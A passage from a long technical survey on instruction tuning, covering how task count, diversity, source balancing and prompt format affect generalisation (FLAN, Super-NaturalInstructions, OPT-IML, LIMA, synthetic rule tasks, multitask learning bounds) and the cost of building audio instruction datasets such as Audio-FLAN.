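| Flan Collection without few-shot prompts | | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| Flan Collection without step-by-step reasoning | | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |

Super-NaturalInstructions has far more tasks than the 2021 FLAN data, but the model trained on it did worse on all four measures than the one trained on FLAN. Its MMLU score of 35.6% was not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

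About 85% of the tasks in the Flan Collection come from Super-NaturalInstructions. Longpre and colleagues tested what each source contributed by weighting all sources equally and leaving out one at a time. The MMLU score was 47.3 with every source included and 46.8 without Super-NaturalInstructions, so removing most of the tasks lowered the score by half a point. Removing the 2021 FLAN data lowered it by 1.6 points, and removing the T0 datasets that FLAN lacked lowered it by 2.6. These differences are small, and their order might change if the training were repeated, but they make it unlikely that the number of tasks drives the result.

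This also casts some doubt on the log-linear curve for the Flan Collection. A random subset of 200 tasks contains perhaps 30 from outside Super-NaturalInstructions, and the full set contains about 280 of them. If those tasks help most on MMLU, the curve partly reflects how many of them each subset included. Longpre and colleagues warn that the curve treats all tasks as equal, and that adding tasks from a single source may eventually stop helping the model.

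The weak results of Super-NaturalInstructions may be due more to the form of its prompts than to their content. Its definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 for a FLAN instruction, and each task has one definition where FLAN has ten templates. For a task about causes and effects, the Super-NaturalInstructions prompt requires the answer "1" or "2", while the FLAN prompt lists the two possible sentences and requires one of them. Iyer and colleagues suspect that Super-NaturalInstructions' very specific format limits transfer. Models trained on other prompts can also transfer poorly to Super-NaturalInstructions. On its test, the 11-billion-parameter T0 scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of the untuned T5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the different style of T0's training prompts.

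The choice of tasks can't explain much of the gap between OPT-IML and the Flan Collection either, since Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in the Flan Collection. OPT-IML, with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.1 on MMLU zero-shot, while T5-XL, with 3 billion, scored 50.3 after tuning on the Flan Collection. The two started from different pretrained models, which could account for much of this. Longpre and colleagues think the tuning itself most likely differed in the wording and mix of the prompts. Iyer and colleagues note that instruction tuning on 1,800 tasks also brought impressive gains on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard to PaLM, a larger model.

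### Reversed tasks

Of the four ingredients that Longpre and colleagues removed, reversed tasks (input inversion) mattered most for zero-shot MMLU. Without them, the score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, nearly the same as T5-XL's score with the 62 datasets of 2021. The score on held-in tasks stayed at 73.8.

This effect is surprisingly large, given that the reversed tasks contain no new labels and the mixture already had 1,800 tasks. Iyer and colleagues instead removed every template that changed the original task, because such templates made tasks hard to categorise. They did not test how this affected performance, but it is another difference between OPT-IML and the Flan Collection.

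### Balancing the sources

Without adjustment, a collection with many tasks dominates the training mixture. In Iyer and colleagues' pool, 71% of the training examples would have come from Super-NaturalInstructions and 5% from FLAN. After trying ten sets of proportions, they chose 25% from Super-NaturalInstructions, 20% from FLAN and 45% from the T0 prompt collection. With the smaller share of Super-NaturalInstructions, the zero-shot score on its tasks in new categories barely changed, going from 52.4 to 54.5, but the score on new tasks in familiar categories fell from 69.3 to 63.0. More training on one collection seems to have helped mainly with tasks similar to those in it.

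Balancing the data sources improved the Flan Collection on every measure. Without it, zero-shot scores fell by 4.9 points on MMLU and 11.1 on BIG-Bench Hard. Longpre and colleagues had no formula for the weights, so they narrowed the options by testing the effect of leaving out each source, then used their own judgement.

FLAN set its limit on dataset size at 3,000. Iyer and colleagues tried eight limits between 128 and 16,384, and all eight gave better average results than no limit. Below about 4,000, the exact value made almost no difference.

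Some small additions to the training mixture had large effects. OPT-IML's zero-shot score on unseen reasoning datasets rose from 2.4 to 31.3 when problems with step-by-step solutions made up 1% of the mixture. Making ordinary conversations 0.5% of the mixture lowered its zero-shot score on word analogies from 17.2 to 10.4 and on detecting stereotypes from 58.9 to 51.9. Iyer and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had become worse at keeping to the required format. They left the conversations out of the final model's training mixture.

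### Mixing prompts with and without worked examples

Most earlier teams had trained for either zero-shot or few-shot prompts. Longpre and colleagues found that training on both improved performance on both, although they had expected a trade-off. Zero-shot scores clearly rose when as few as 5% of the training prompts were few-shot, and the best results came when the share was anywhere from 10% to 90%. When they removed few-shot prompts, MMLU scores fell by 3 points in zero-shot tests and almost 14 points in few-shot tests, but the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard rose slightly, from 26.2 to 27.6.

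Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct on definitions alone, two worked examples alone, or both, then tested each version on different kinds of prompt.

| Training prompts | Tested with the definition | Tested with two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 42.1 | 49.0 |

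A model trained only on examples made little use of a definition. The model trained on both examples and definitions scored at most three points below the specialist in either test.

Iyer and colleagues got a different result. When they added up to five worked examples to some of OPT-IML's training prompts, its average five-shot score fell from 56.0 to between 51.6 and 55.0, depending on the version. The model had apparently overfitted to the three line breaks that always separated the examples in training. When they used two line breaks at test time, every version trained on worked examples did better than the one that wasn't. Longpre and colleagues varied the separators in their training prompts, which may be why they avoided this problem.

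### Training recipes in 2026

Labelled tasks now share the training data with much other material. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own device, that was fine-tuned on about 3.16 million examples. Most came from open datasets for mathematics, programming, factual questions and open-ended writing, and the developers generated others to fill gaps. Open-ended and multilingual writing makes up about 16% of the tokens. The developers sorted the examples into 1,511 narrow categories, which they used to set quotas and decide what to generate. Super-NaturalInstructions has a similar number of tasks, but each of those has its own definition and test items, whereas these categories are labels for planning the mixture.

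Balancing different kinds of training data is still a problem. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports that mathematics and programming needed opposite kinds of data in experiments on fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. The proposed explanation is that a model of this size has too little capacity for both, and it is not yet known whether larger models have the same difficulty. Wei and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why small versions of FLAN failed, but here the conflict is between two areas that the training covers.

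Developers can also move instructions into pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) compares models with 600 million parameters that differ only in their pretraining data. One trained on synthetic text that already contained instructions and answers in the required formats, and it had no separate tuning stage. The others trained on English Wikipedia or on educational documents, and neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers at first. Further training on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam-style questions taught them the format, but they remained 16 to 17 points behind the first model on multiple-choice tests and no better than chance on MMLU.

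The experiments that varied the number of tasks date from 2021 and 2022 and used models trained mostly on ordinary text. Much of the early gain came from teaching these models to treat an instruction as a request and answer in the right form. A model that has already learned this in pretraining has less to gain from another thousand FLAN-style tasks, and it is unclear how much of the log-linear growth would remain for such a model.

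## Why training on more tasks helps with new ones

Two explanations could account for the rise in scores on new tasks. The first is that training on many tasks teaches the model the general skill of working out an answer from an instruction. A model trained on ten tasks can learn a separate method for each and use the instruction only to identify the task. With a thousand tasks, separate methods become harder to store, and following the instruction becomes the easier way to fit the data. The second explanation is that the model already learned most of these tasks in pretraining, and tuning only gets it to use those abilities or shows it what form an answer should take.

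If a model learns to handle new tasks by training on many others, developers of audio models need many audio tasks. If the ability comes from pretraining instead, a few examples may be enough, but only for what the pretraining data covered.

### Applying a rule the model has never seen

The first explanation is hard to test on an ordinary language model, because its pretraining text may contain almost any task. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. Each input contains a replacement rule and a string of letters, and the model has to apply the rule once, at the first place it fits.

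| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | iss → art |
| String | mississippi |
| Correct output | martissippi |

The rule is the instruction and the string is the input. The models had the same design as GPT-2, but with only six layers and a vocabulary of 29 symbols, the 26 letters and three markers. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on one million examples and changed only the number of rules. A model trained on 100 rules had 10,000 strings per rule, while one trained on 10,000 rules had 100. The test had 100,000 items, all with rules absent from training.

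Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new rules, even with over 3,000 examples of each. Accuracy rose sharply at around 400 rules. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always generalised, even with only a handful of examples of each.

A model can fit 200 rules by storing each one separately, but the stored rules don't help with the 201st. The model must also store more with each added rule, whereas a general procedure for finding and replacing letters stays the same size however many rules there are. At some point the general procedure takes less storage than the separate rules, which would explain why the change is so sudden. This account of what happens inside the model is a guess, though, because the experiment measured only accuracy.

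In a second version of the task, the rule sometimes did not apply to the string, and the model had to return the string unchanged. For example, the rule above leaves "canada" as it is. Models trained on fewer than about 400 rules returned every string unchanged, including those that needed a replacement. This shortcut is useful to a model that treats each rule as a separate case, because with 100 rules and a tenth of the examples needing no change, "copy the string" is about eleven times as common as any single rule. Raising the share of examples that needed no change from 10% to 50% made little difference to the number of rules needed.

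### Rare rules and rules that are too similar

Real collections have far more examples of some tasks than of others. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues kept the million examples but spread them unevenly, so that a few rules were very common and most were rare. Models trained on 10,000 or 100,000 rules still performed well. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once the distribution became too uneven.

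They explain the drop by saying that more than half of the 1,000 rules then each made up less than 0.1% of the data, so the model effectively trained on fewer than 500. This can't be quite right, since 0.1% of a million is still 1,000 examples, and models trained on many more rules succeeded with far fewer examples of each. The drop more likely depends on how much of the training goes to the few common rules, because a model can eliminate most of its loss by memorising those.

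Training on many rules was also not enough if the rules were too alike. In one experiment, every rule used letters in blocks, such as "aaabbbccc". Others used repeating patterns, such as "abcabc", or mirrored ones, such as "abccbaabc". An earlier and shorter paper on the same experiments, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), reports that a model trained on long patterns of one kind could apply new rules of the same kind and length, but scored zero on rules with shorter patterns or none. Mixing blocks with repeating patterns did not help, but mixing all three kinds allowed the model to handle even rules with no pattern. This took many more rules than before, with 500 being too few and 5,000 giving high accuracy.

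Variety in the strings had a similar effect. The next table gives accuracy on strings in which the letters to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times.

| Occurrences in each training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| Always 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| Always 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

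Training on 500 rules with varied strings gave a better result than training on 1,000 rules with strings that all had the same number of occurrences, except when that number was ten. But no amount of variety in the strings made up for having only 200 rules.

A developer can't infer from these thresholds how many language tasks they need, because every rule here applies the same operation to different letters. An unseen rule is therefore much less new than a type of task that FLAN had not trained on. The experiment with letter patterns comes closer to testing a new type of task, and in it the models needed both more rules and more kinds of rule.

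### The same experiment on pretrained models

Most pretrained language models can already replace one string with another, so Zhang and colleagues made the task harder for Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model was given a sentence, a word to replace and a new word, and had to shift each letter of the new word a given number of places along the alphabet before putting it in the sentence. For example, if the new word was "dog" and the shift was three, it had to write "grj". Every training set had 40,000 sentences, 40% of which needed no change, and the training and test words came from separate lists.

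Llama-2's results resembled those of the small models. With few distinct instructions, it handled only the sentences that needed no change, and it learned to replace and encrypt words as the number of instructions grew. Pretraining had probably taught it both steps, at least roughly, but it still needed a wide range of instructions to learn to combine them on request.

A follow-up, *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), used algebra. The instruction was a rule such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), and the model had to find the part of a long expression that fitted the rule and rewrite it. In (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², a stands for 2x + 5 and b for 3y − 6. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another pretrained model, on 50,000 examples and varied the number of rules. Training on more rules again made the model more accurate on unseen rules, even though it saw fewer examples of each rule.

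They also trained a specialist model, which only had to apply a fixed set of rules, but to more complicated expressions than those in its training data. Replacing some of that data with examples of other rules improved its accuracy, but replacing too much reduced accuracy because too few examples of the fixed rules remained. A developer who already knows which tasks matter can therefore lose accuracy on them by using too much of the training data for other tasks.

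### What more examples per task cannot fix

Learning theory gives a reason to expect that the number of tasks matters separately from the number of examples. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) describes a learner that meets many related tasks. Its environment is a probability distribution over tasks, Q, and training draws n tasks at random from Q, then m labelled examples of each. Japanese character recognition is one such environment. In an experiment that Baxter recounts, a similarity measure learned from 400 characters was then used to learn 2,600 others.

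In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) proved a tighter result for learners with two parts. The first part, h, turns an input into features, and all tasks share it. The second part, f, turns those features into an answer, and each task has its own. For a new task, the learner keeps h and fits a new f to m examples of that task.

The result limits the excess error, which is the average error on new tasks minus the lowest error that any permitted choice of h and f could achieve. With n tasks and m examples of each, the limit typically has this form, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

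excess error ≤ A/√n + B/√m + √(8 ln(4/δ)/n)

A grows with the range of features the learner can choose from, and B reflects how hard it is to fit f once the features are known. Only the middle term contains m, so more examples of each task can't shrink the other two.

Suppose, for illustration, that A and B are both 1, leaving out the last term, which also shrinks as n grows. With 100 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, the limit is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. Raising the total to 100 million examples would lower the limit only to 0.101 if the extra examples came from the same tasks, but to 0.02 if they came from having a hundred times as many tasks.

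Maurer and colleagues explain the term in n with an extreme case in which each task has only one possible example. Drawing that example again adds nothing, so the learner has n data points however large m is. Something similar may hold for instruction tuning if following instructions is treated as a single skill, turning a description into a behaviour, and each training task as one example of that skill.

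Baxter's theorem is only an analogy for zero-shot generalisation, because its learner gets m examples of the new task, whereas a zero-shot model gets only the instruction. The formula is also an upper limit, and actual errors can be much lower, so the theorem is better evidence that more tasks help than of how much they help. It requires at least 6,400 tasks to guarantee an error within 0.1 of the training error, but FLAN got useful results from a few dozen datasets.

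Both results assume that new tasks come from the same distribution Q as the training tasks. Even then, they limit only the average error. As Baxter points out, a learner can do well on average but very badly on some tasks. If the average error is 0.1, up to a fifth of new tasks could have an error of 0.5 or more. Wei and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption when they tested FLAN, by removing every dataset of the type under test from the training data. The theorems don't cover this case, so FLAN's success needs a further explanation.

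### Tasks outside the training distribution

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the conditions under which a model generalises beyond the tasks it trained on. They used simple tasks so that they could measure how different the tasks were. Each task is defined by a list of ten coefficients, w, with y = w · x, and the model has to work out how y depends on x from up to 50 examples in its prompt. Treated as vectors, the lists all have the same length, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two vectors measures how different their tasks are.

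The researchers trained models on tasks within a certain angle of one fixed point on a sphere and tested them over the whole sphere. When the angle was below about 120°, the models did well only inside the training region. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite the fixed point. With noise in the examples, the threshold rose to about 135°.

This is generalisation only slightly outside the training distribution, because in ten dimensions the training region, which extends 120° from a point, covers about 94% of the sphere. Models trained on narrower regions transferred less well. Once the training region reached about 45°, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, models did better on the far side of the sphere than an ideal statistical method that assumed every task came from the training region.

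Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the width of the region. Models trained on few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region could do new tasks from that region, but only those trained on many tasks from a wide region could do tasks from anywhere on the sphere. The number of tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of their breadth, as the letter-pattern experiment also suggested.

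Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved a related result for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their model could generalise to any task whose coefficients can be made by scaling and adding those of its training tasks, including combinations that never occurred in training, but not to other tasks. For example, if no training task used the tenth coefficient, the model could not learn a task that did from its prompt. Training on several overlapping groups of tasks also made learning faster, because the model first learned what the groups had in common and then learned the rest quickly.

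Goddard and colleagues found that models trained on tasks from a narrow region of their sphere did poorly on tasks outside it, even though the tasks in that region together span all ten dimensions. Generalising to a new task seems to require that it lie within the span of the training tasks, but for an ordinary transformer that isn't sufficient.

### Tools for agents

Breadth has also mattered in recent training of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as web search. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on tasks involving 373 real tools, some for general use and others for finance, biology, medicine or academic research. To make sure every task had a solution, they ran the tools first and then had a language model write a question that the results would answer. Each task had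 its own set of 15 to 50 tools.

One comparison used two training sets, each with 48,000 worked solutions from the same teacher model. Training on tasks that needed only web search and browsing gave an average test score of 22.5, while training on tasks that drew on all 373 tools gave 32.2.

A broad training set also generalised better than a larger, narrower one. Chen and colleagues kept one set at 12,000 examples while widening its tools from one field to four. They limited another to search and browsing while increasing it from 12,000 examples to 48,000. The model trained on the broader set scored higher on benchmarks outside the training distribution, with a quarter of the data. Adding more search tasks mainly improved performance on similar tasks, and at larger sizes the model trained on them often fell further behind on other tasks.

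In a third comparison, they varied which finance tools appeared together without adding new ones. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. Adding tools from other fields kept scores rising for longer.

The full training raised the average score on nine benchmarks outside the training distribution by 22 points. It included a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. This stage helped slightly more when the tools covered more fields, adding 4.6 points with one field and 5.6 with four.

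Some of this improvement may come from shared subject matter rather than a general skill in using tools, since both the training tools and several of the benchmarks cover finance or medicine. The two smallest gains, both about 7.5 points, were on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs software, and Toolathlon, which has 604 tools from 32 applications. Still, these gains are evidence of some transfer to unfamiliar tools. By contrast, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for web research averaged 5.8 points less than the untuned model on the four benchmarks with specialised tools, although it did slightly better on the one about finance.

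### A thousand well-chosen examples

If tuning mainly brings out what a model already knows, it should not take much data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* on the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

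Their training set had 1,000 examples. 750 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, one from each of 50 tasks. The answers all had a similar style, but the requests were as varied as possible.

On 300 new requests, crowd workers compared the tuned model's answers with those of other models. They rated its answers equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers checked 20 answers to requests unlike anything in the training set and judged nine excellent, seven adequate and four failures.

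After training on the first 1,000 examples, none of which was a conversation, the model failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations and trained again from the pretrained model. This time it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent answers rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples can hardly have taught the model how to hold a conversation, so it must have learned most of that from pretraining.

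Breadth seems to have mattered for LIMA too. In experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version, using 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement. But 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, with questions on many subjects, worked better than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every request begins with "how to". The two sites differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, so this is only suggestive. LIMA's training set has few examples but covers many kinds of request, so its success doesn't show that a narrow set would be enough.

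The test also favoured abilities that models can learn well from web text. People often ask for advice, recipes and travel plans online and get answers. Crowd workers who compare two such answers may reward style as much as correctness. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks such as inference, where FLAN's gains were large and the answer is either right or wrong.

### Training with simplified or wrong instructions

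In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested whether a model needs the content of its instructions. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct on Super-NaturalInstructions, changing one part of the prompt at a time.

First they simplified the task definitions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of possible answers, and for tasks that require writing text they removed the definition entirely. Models trained this way did almost as well on unseen tasks as models trained with full definitions. Next they restored the definitions and replaced the worked example in each prompt with one whose answer was wrong but had the right form. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task. With 200, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

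Much of what the models had learned was the form of the answer. Before tuning, the model gave one of the permitted answers to only 27% of the classification questions. Training on a single item per task raised this to 97%, and accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%. Choosing at random from the permitted answers would score 42.6%, which suggests that almost all of this improvement came from learning to give a permitted answer. Training on 200 items per task added some real ability, raising accuracy to 52%.

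A model may also be able to do a task but score poorly because it answers in the wrong format, as Kung and Peng found when they forced models to choose a permitted answer. The Tk-Instruct model in this table was trained on ten items per task.

| Model | Answers in a permitted form | Accuracy on classification |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100% | 42.7% |
| Tk-Instruct | 96.2% | 44.3% |
| Tk-Instruct, forced to choose | 100% | 47.1% |
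| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% |
| T0, forced to choose | 100% | 51.3% |

T0 seemed to do worse than guessing, but once its answers were in the right format, it did better than both guessing and Tk-Instruct. Comparisons between task collections can therefore be misleading when a test requires one collection's format.

The experiments don't show that models ignore instructions, because each one left the models another source of information about the task. Prompts with simplified definitions still had two correct worked examples, from which a model could work out the task, and prompts with wrong examples still had a full definition. When Wei and colleagues left task descriptions out of FLAN's training and gave no examples, the average score fell by 18 points. Wrong examples also lowered scores when Kung and Peng used them at test time, so the models did use the examples.

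Kung and Peng's results for Alpaca, however, suggest that it had learned more than the form of an answer. Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on a broad set of requests, but not on Super-NaturalInstructions. When its test prompts had simplified task definitions instead of full ones, its score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, though its classification score fell by only 3.4 points. A model that had learned only the form of an answer would not have lost almost ten points on writing tasks. Kung and Peng studied no model above 7 billion parameters, and they note that larger ones might behave differently.

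### Training without any instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on only the answers from LIMA's 1,030 examples, including the conversations, and left the instructions blank. This method raises only p(answer), whereas ordinary instruction tuning raises p(answer | instruction).

A language model then judged the model trained on answers alone against the same pretrained model after ordinary tuning on the same data. Two equally good models would each win half the time. The model trained on answers alone won 43.3% of comparisons when the pretrained model was Llama-2 and 43.7% when it was OLMo, an open model of the same size. Without any tuning, Llama-2 won 2.4% and OLMo won 4.7%.

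This works only if the pretrained model can already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction. Untuned Llama-2 did so in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, so tuning did not improve the matching in either model. An untuned model can rank the right answer above a wrong one and still give both a very low probability, because it gives quite different text a higher one. Training on answers makes both more probable.

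Fewer than 10% of the answers begin by repeating the request. This repetition might have given the model a hint, but removing it left OLMo's result almost the same.

The researchers then trained models on a single narrow task. This table gives the share of comparisons each model won against a model with ordinary instruction tuning.

| Training data | Llama-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
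| Varied answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could answer in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. A model trained on mathematics problems used the style of its training data when given similar problems. It wrote more general answers to other requests, but often ended them with the marker and number that close every solution in its training set.

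Chess was the exception, as models trained on chess games answered almost every request with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nearly all chess games start in one of a few ways, so the model learns to assign high probability to those openings. The chess inputs were also just two players' ratings, which look nothing like a request.

Llama-2 could even follow instructions without instruction tuning. The researchers wrote three rules that adjusted its word probabilities as it produced an answer. The first made it more likely to stop as the answer grew longer, the second made it less likely to repeat words, and the third raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular words and symbols. With these rules, it won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best of the models trained on one task.

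Two points limit what this shows. First, pretraining data increasingly contains instructions with answers, and nobody outside Meta can rule that out for Llama-2. But OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and its results were similar, so such data is a less likely explanation. Second, a win rate of 20% or 30% is far below the 50% that would mean equal performance. The single-task models followed instructions to some extent, but for Llama-2, training on varied answers without instructions was roughly twice as successful, so breadth still helped.

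### Where each explanation holds

Neither explanation accounts for all of these results. The small models that learned to rewrite strings had no pretraining, so tuning had no earlier ability to bring out, and whether they could follow a new rule depended on breadth alone. The model tuned only on poems had no such breadth, so its ability to write about US states must have come from pretraining.

Learning the form of an answer is also too small a change to explain all the gains from adding tasks to the Flan Collection, where performance was still rising at about 1,800 tasks. In Kung and Peng's experiment, the model had learned the permitted answers after one item per task. Further gains must come from something else, such as better use of the instruction or practice at skills that pretraining had only partly taught.

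Leaving out the instructions clearly lowered FLAN's scores but did little harm in the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues. This may be because FLAN's training without instructions kept the passage or sentence in the prompt, which taught the model to respond to a text alone by doing whichever task seemed to fit. Hewitt and colleagues trained on answers alone, with an empty prompt, so their model had no such habit to learn.

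A pretrained model seems to need more varied instruction tuning when a task is less familiar. Writing a recipe is so familiar that almost any tuning is enough. But replacing a word with an encrypted one combines two familiar steps in an unusual way, and Llama-2 had to be trained on many different instructions to learn it.

Sound is harder for a language model pretrained only on text. Such a model can interpret the request "How does the speaker feel?" and can have learned from novels and transcripts how an angry person talks. But it hasn't been trained on an audio encoder's vectors, and no amount of tuning on text can teach it which of them indicate anger. The second explanation therefore suggests a solution for audio only if training can first turn the sound into something the model processes like a description in words. A text model that already follows instructions might then need few audio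 tasks, or none.

Where that connection is missing, the model has to learn from labelled audio, and the evidence for training on many tasks suggests that a new task would help more than extra hours of a task it already has. The kind of task matters too. Transcribing speech, translating it and answering questions about its content all depend mainly on the words. If the result on spans carries over to real models, adding more tasks like these would not teach a model to recognise anger in a voice, just as the linear model could not learn to use a coefficient that was absent from all its training tasks.

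## What one more task costs in text and in audio

Super-NaturalInstructions required little new labelling. Its contributors wrote instructions for already labelled text, or for puzzles whose answers a program could compute. People building audio collections can do the same for some tasks, but they run out of labelled recordings much sooner.

### Writing a task for Super-NaturalInstructions

The collection grew out of an earlier one with 61 tasks of six types. Wang and colleagues published an open call for more, and 88 people contributed, some of them for a class project. The expanded collection had 1,616 tasks of 76 types, or about 18 tasks per contributor.

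A contributor began by choosing a source, which could be a public dataset, a by-product of building one (such as quality ratings for draft questions), or a puzzle that takes a few sentences to explain, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. The contributor then wrote a definition of the task and added correct and incorrect examples, with a short explanation of each. The average task has 2.8 correct examples and 2.4 incorrect ones. In one task, the model has to answer a question using a given statement. The statement is that sharks have sharp jaws to catch their prey, the question is what they have to catch their prey, and the incorrect answer given as an example is "Sharp claws". Wang and colleagues encouraged contributors to reuse any instructions that the makers of a dataset had already written for their own annotators.

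A program then checked each task for missing fields, repeated items and badly unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors reviewed the wording, usually in four to six rounds over several days, until they thought an average speaker of the language could do the task from the instruction alone. For English tasks, three crowd workers then commented on the definition and the examples, and one of the paper's authors made corrections.

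Wang and colleagues don't report hours or pay, but if each submission contained one task, the 1,616 tasks went through about 6,500 to 9,700 rounds of review, at four to six rounds each. The 1,040 English tasks also needed about 3,100 sets of comments from crowd workers.

Adding two incorrect examples to prompts that already had a definition and two correct examples left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6. A later team could therefore skip writing incorrect examples and explanations without lowering its score on this test.

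This was still little work for the roughly five million examples it produced. The labels already existed, so a contributor's work was mostly writing. Because inputs and outputs were all text, every task fitted the same file format, reviewers could judge an example by reading it, and one automatic measure, ROUGE-L, could score every task.

### The same steps for sound

In *Audio-FLAN*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set out to build an audio equivalent of FLAN. Like the FLAN team, they converted existing datasets because creating new ones would have taken too much time and money. They turned 52 datasets into 80 tasks.

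| Domain | Tasks answered in text | Tasks answered in sound | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 20 | 14 | 100.4 million |
| Music | 21 | 7 | 2.2 million |
| Other sound | 10 | 8 | 5.9 million |
| Total | 51 | 29 | 108.5 million |

Writing the instructions was the easy part. The team wrote a template for each task, such as "Please translate the speech into the text in English." GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five new versions of each template, and one of Meta's Llama models generated many more from those. Software then checked that each version still pointed to the right recording and had a valid format, and people stepped in only if the model couldn't produce a valid one. These checks don't catch errors of meaning. One sample translation instruction that Xue and colleagues print contains the phrase "into Mandarin English text", which a reviewer for Super-NaturalInstructions would probably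 have returned for correction.

The tasks depended on which labels the datasets had. Speech recognition, for example, needs recordings with transcripts, and emotion recognition needs recordings with emotion labels. One dataset can often serve several tasks. All 16 speech recognition datasets are also used for text-to-speech, which swaps the input and the output, much as FLAN's reversed tasks did. LibriTTS-R, a collection of read speech with transcripts, serves at least seven tasks, including recognising a speaker's gender and deciding whether two recordings contain the same paragraph.

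Many other tasks have only one dataset, including 17 of the 28 music tasks and speech emotion recognition, which has 29 hours of recordings in a collection of about 105,000. A model trained on one dataset can learn the habits of its speakers or the sound of its studio and still score well on held-out recordings from the same source. FLAN also did better on unseen clusters when each training cluster had several datasets.

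### Tasks made by damaging a recording

Where no suitable labels existed, Xue and colleagues could sometimes make a task by damaging a clean recording. The damaged version was the input and the original was the correct answer.

| Task | What the software does to the clean recording |
|---|---|
| Denoising | Adds background noise |
| Dereverberation | Adds the echoes of a real or simulated room |
| Declipping | Cuts off the loudest peaks |
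| Bandwidth extension | Lowers the sampling rate, which removes high frequencies |
| Speaker extraction | Mixes in other voices, and supplies a sample of the wanted voice |
| Inpainting | Cuts out short pieces |

Denoising is a good example of how cheap this is. If x is the clean speech and n is a recording of noise, the input is x + g·n and the target is x. The number g sets how loud the noise is. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

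ratio = 10 · log₁₀(power of x / power of g·n)

If x and n are equally powerful, g = 1 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels and g = 0.1 gives 20 decibels. Combining one recorded sentence with 100 noise recordings at five levels makes 500 examples, and nobody has to listen to any of them. The same mixtures can train a model to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio, because the software set the ratio and the correct answer is therefore known.

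Existing labels can be combined in a similar way. Audio-FLAN has five tasks that compare two pieces of music, for instance by tempo or key. Tempo labels for 1,000 pieces would be enough to work out the answers for all 499,500 possible pairs. The five comparison tasks have 570,000 examples in total, while the ten tasks about an overall property of one piece, such as its genre or key, have 340,000.

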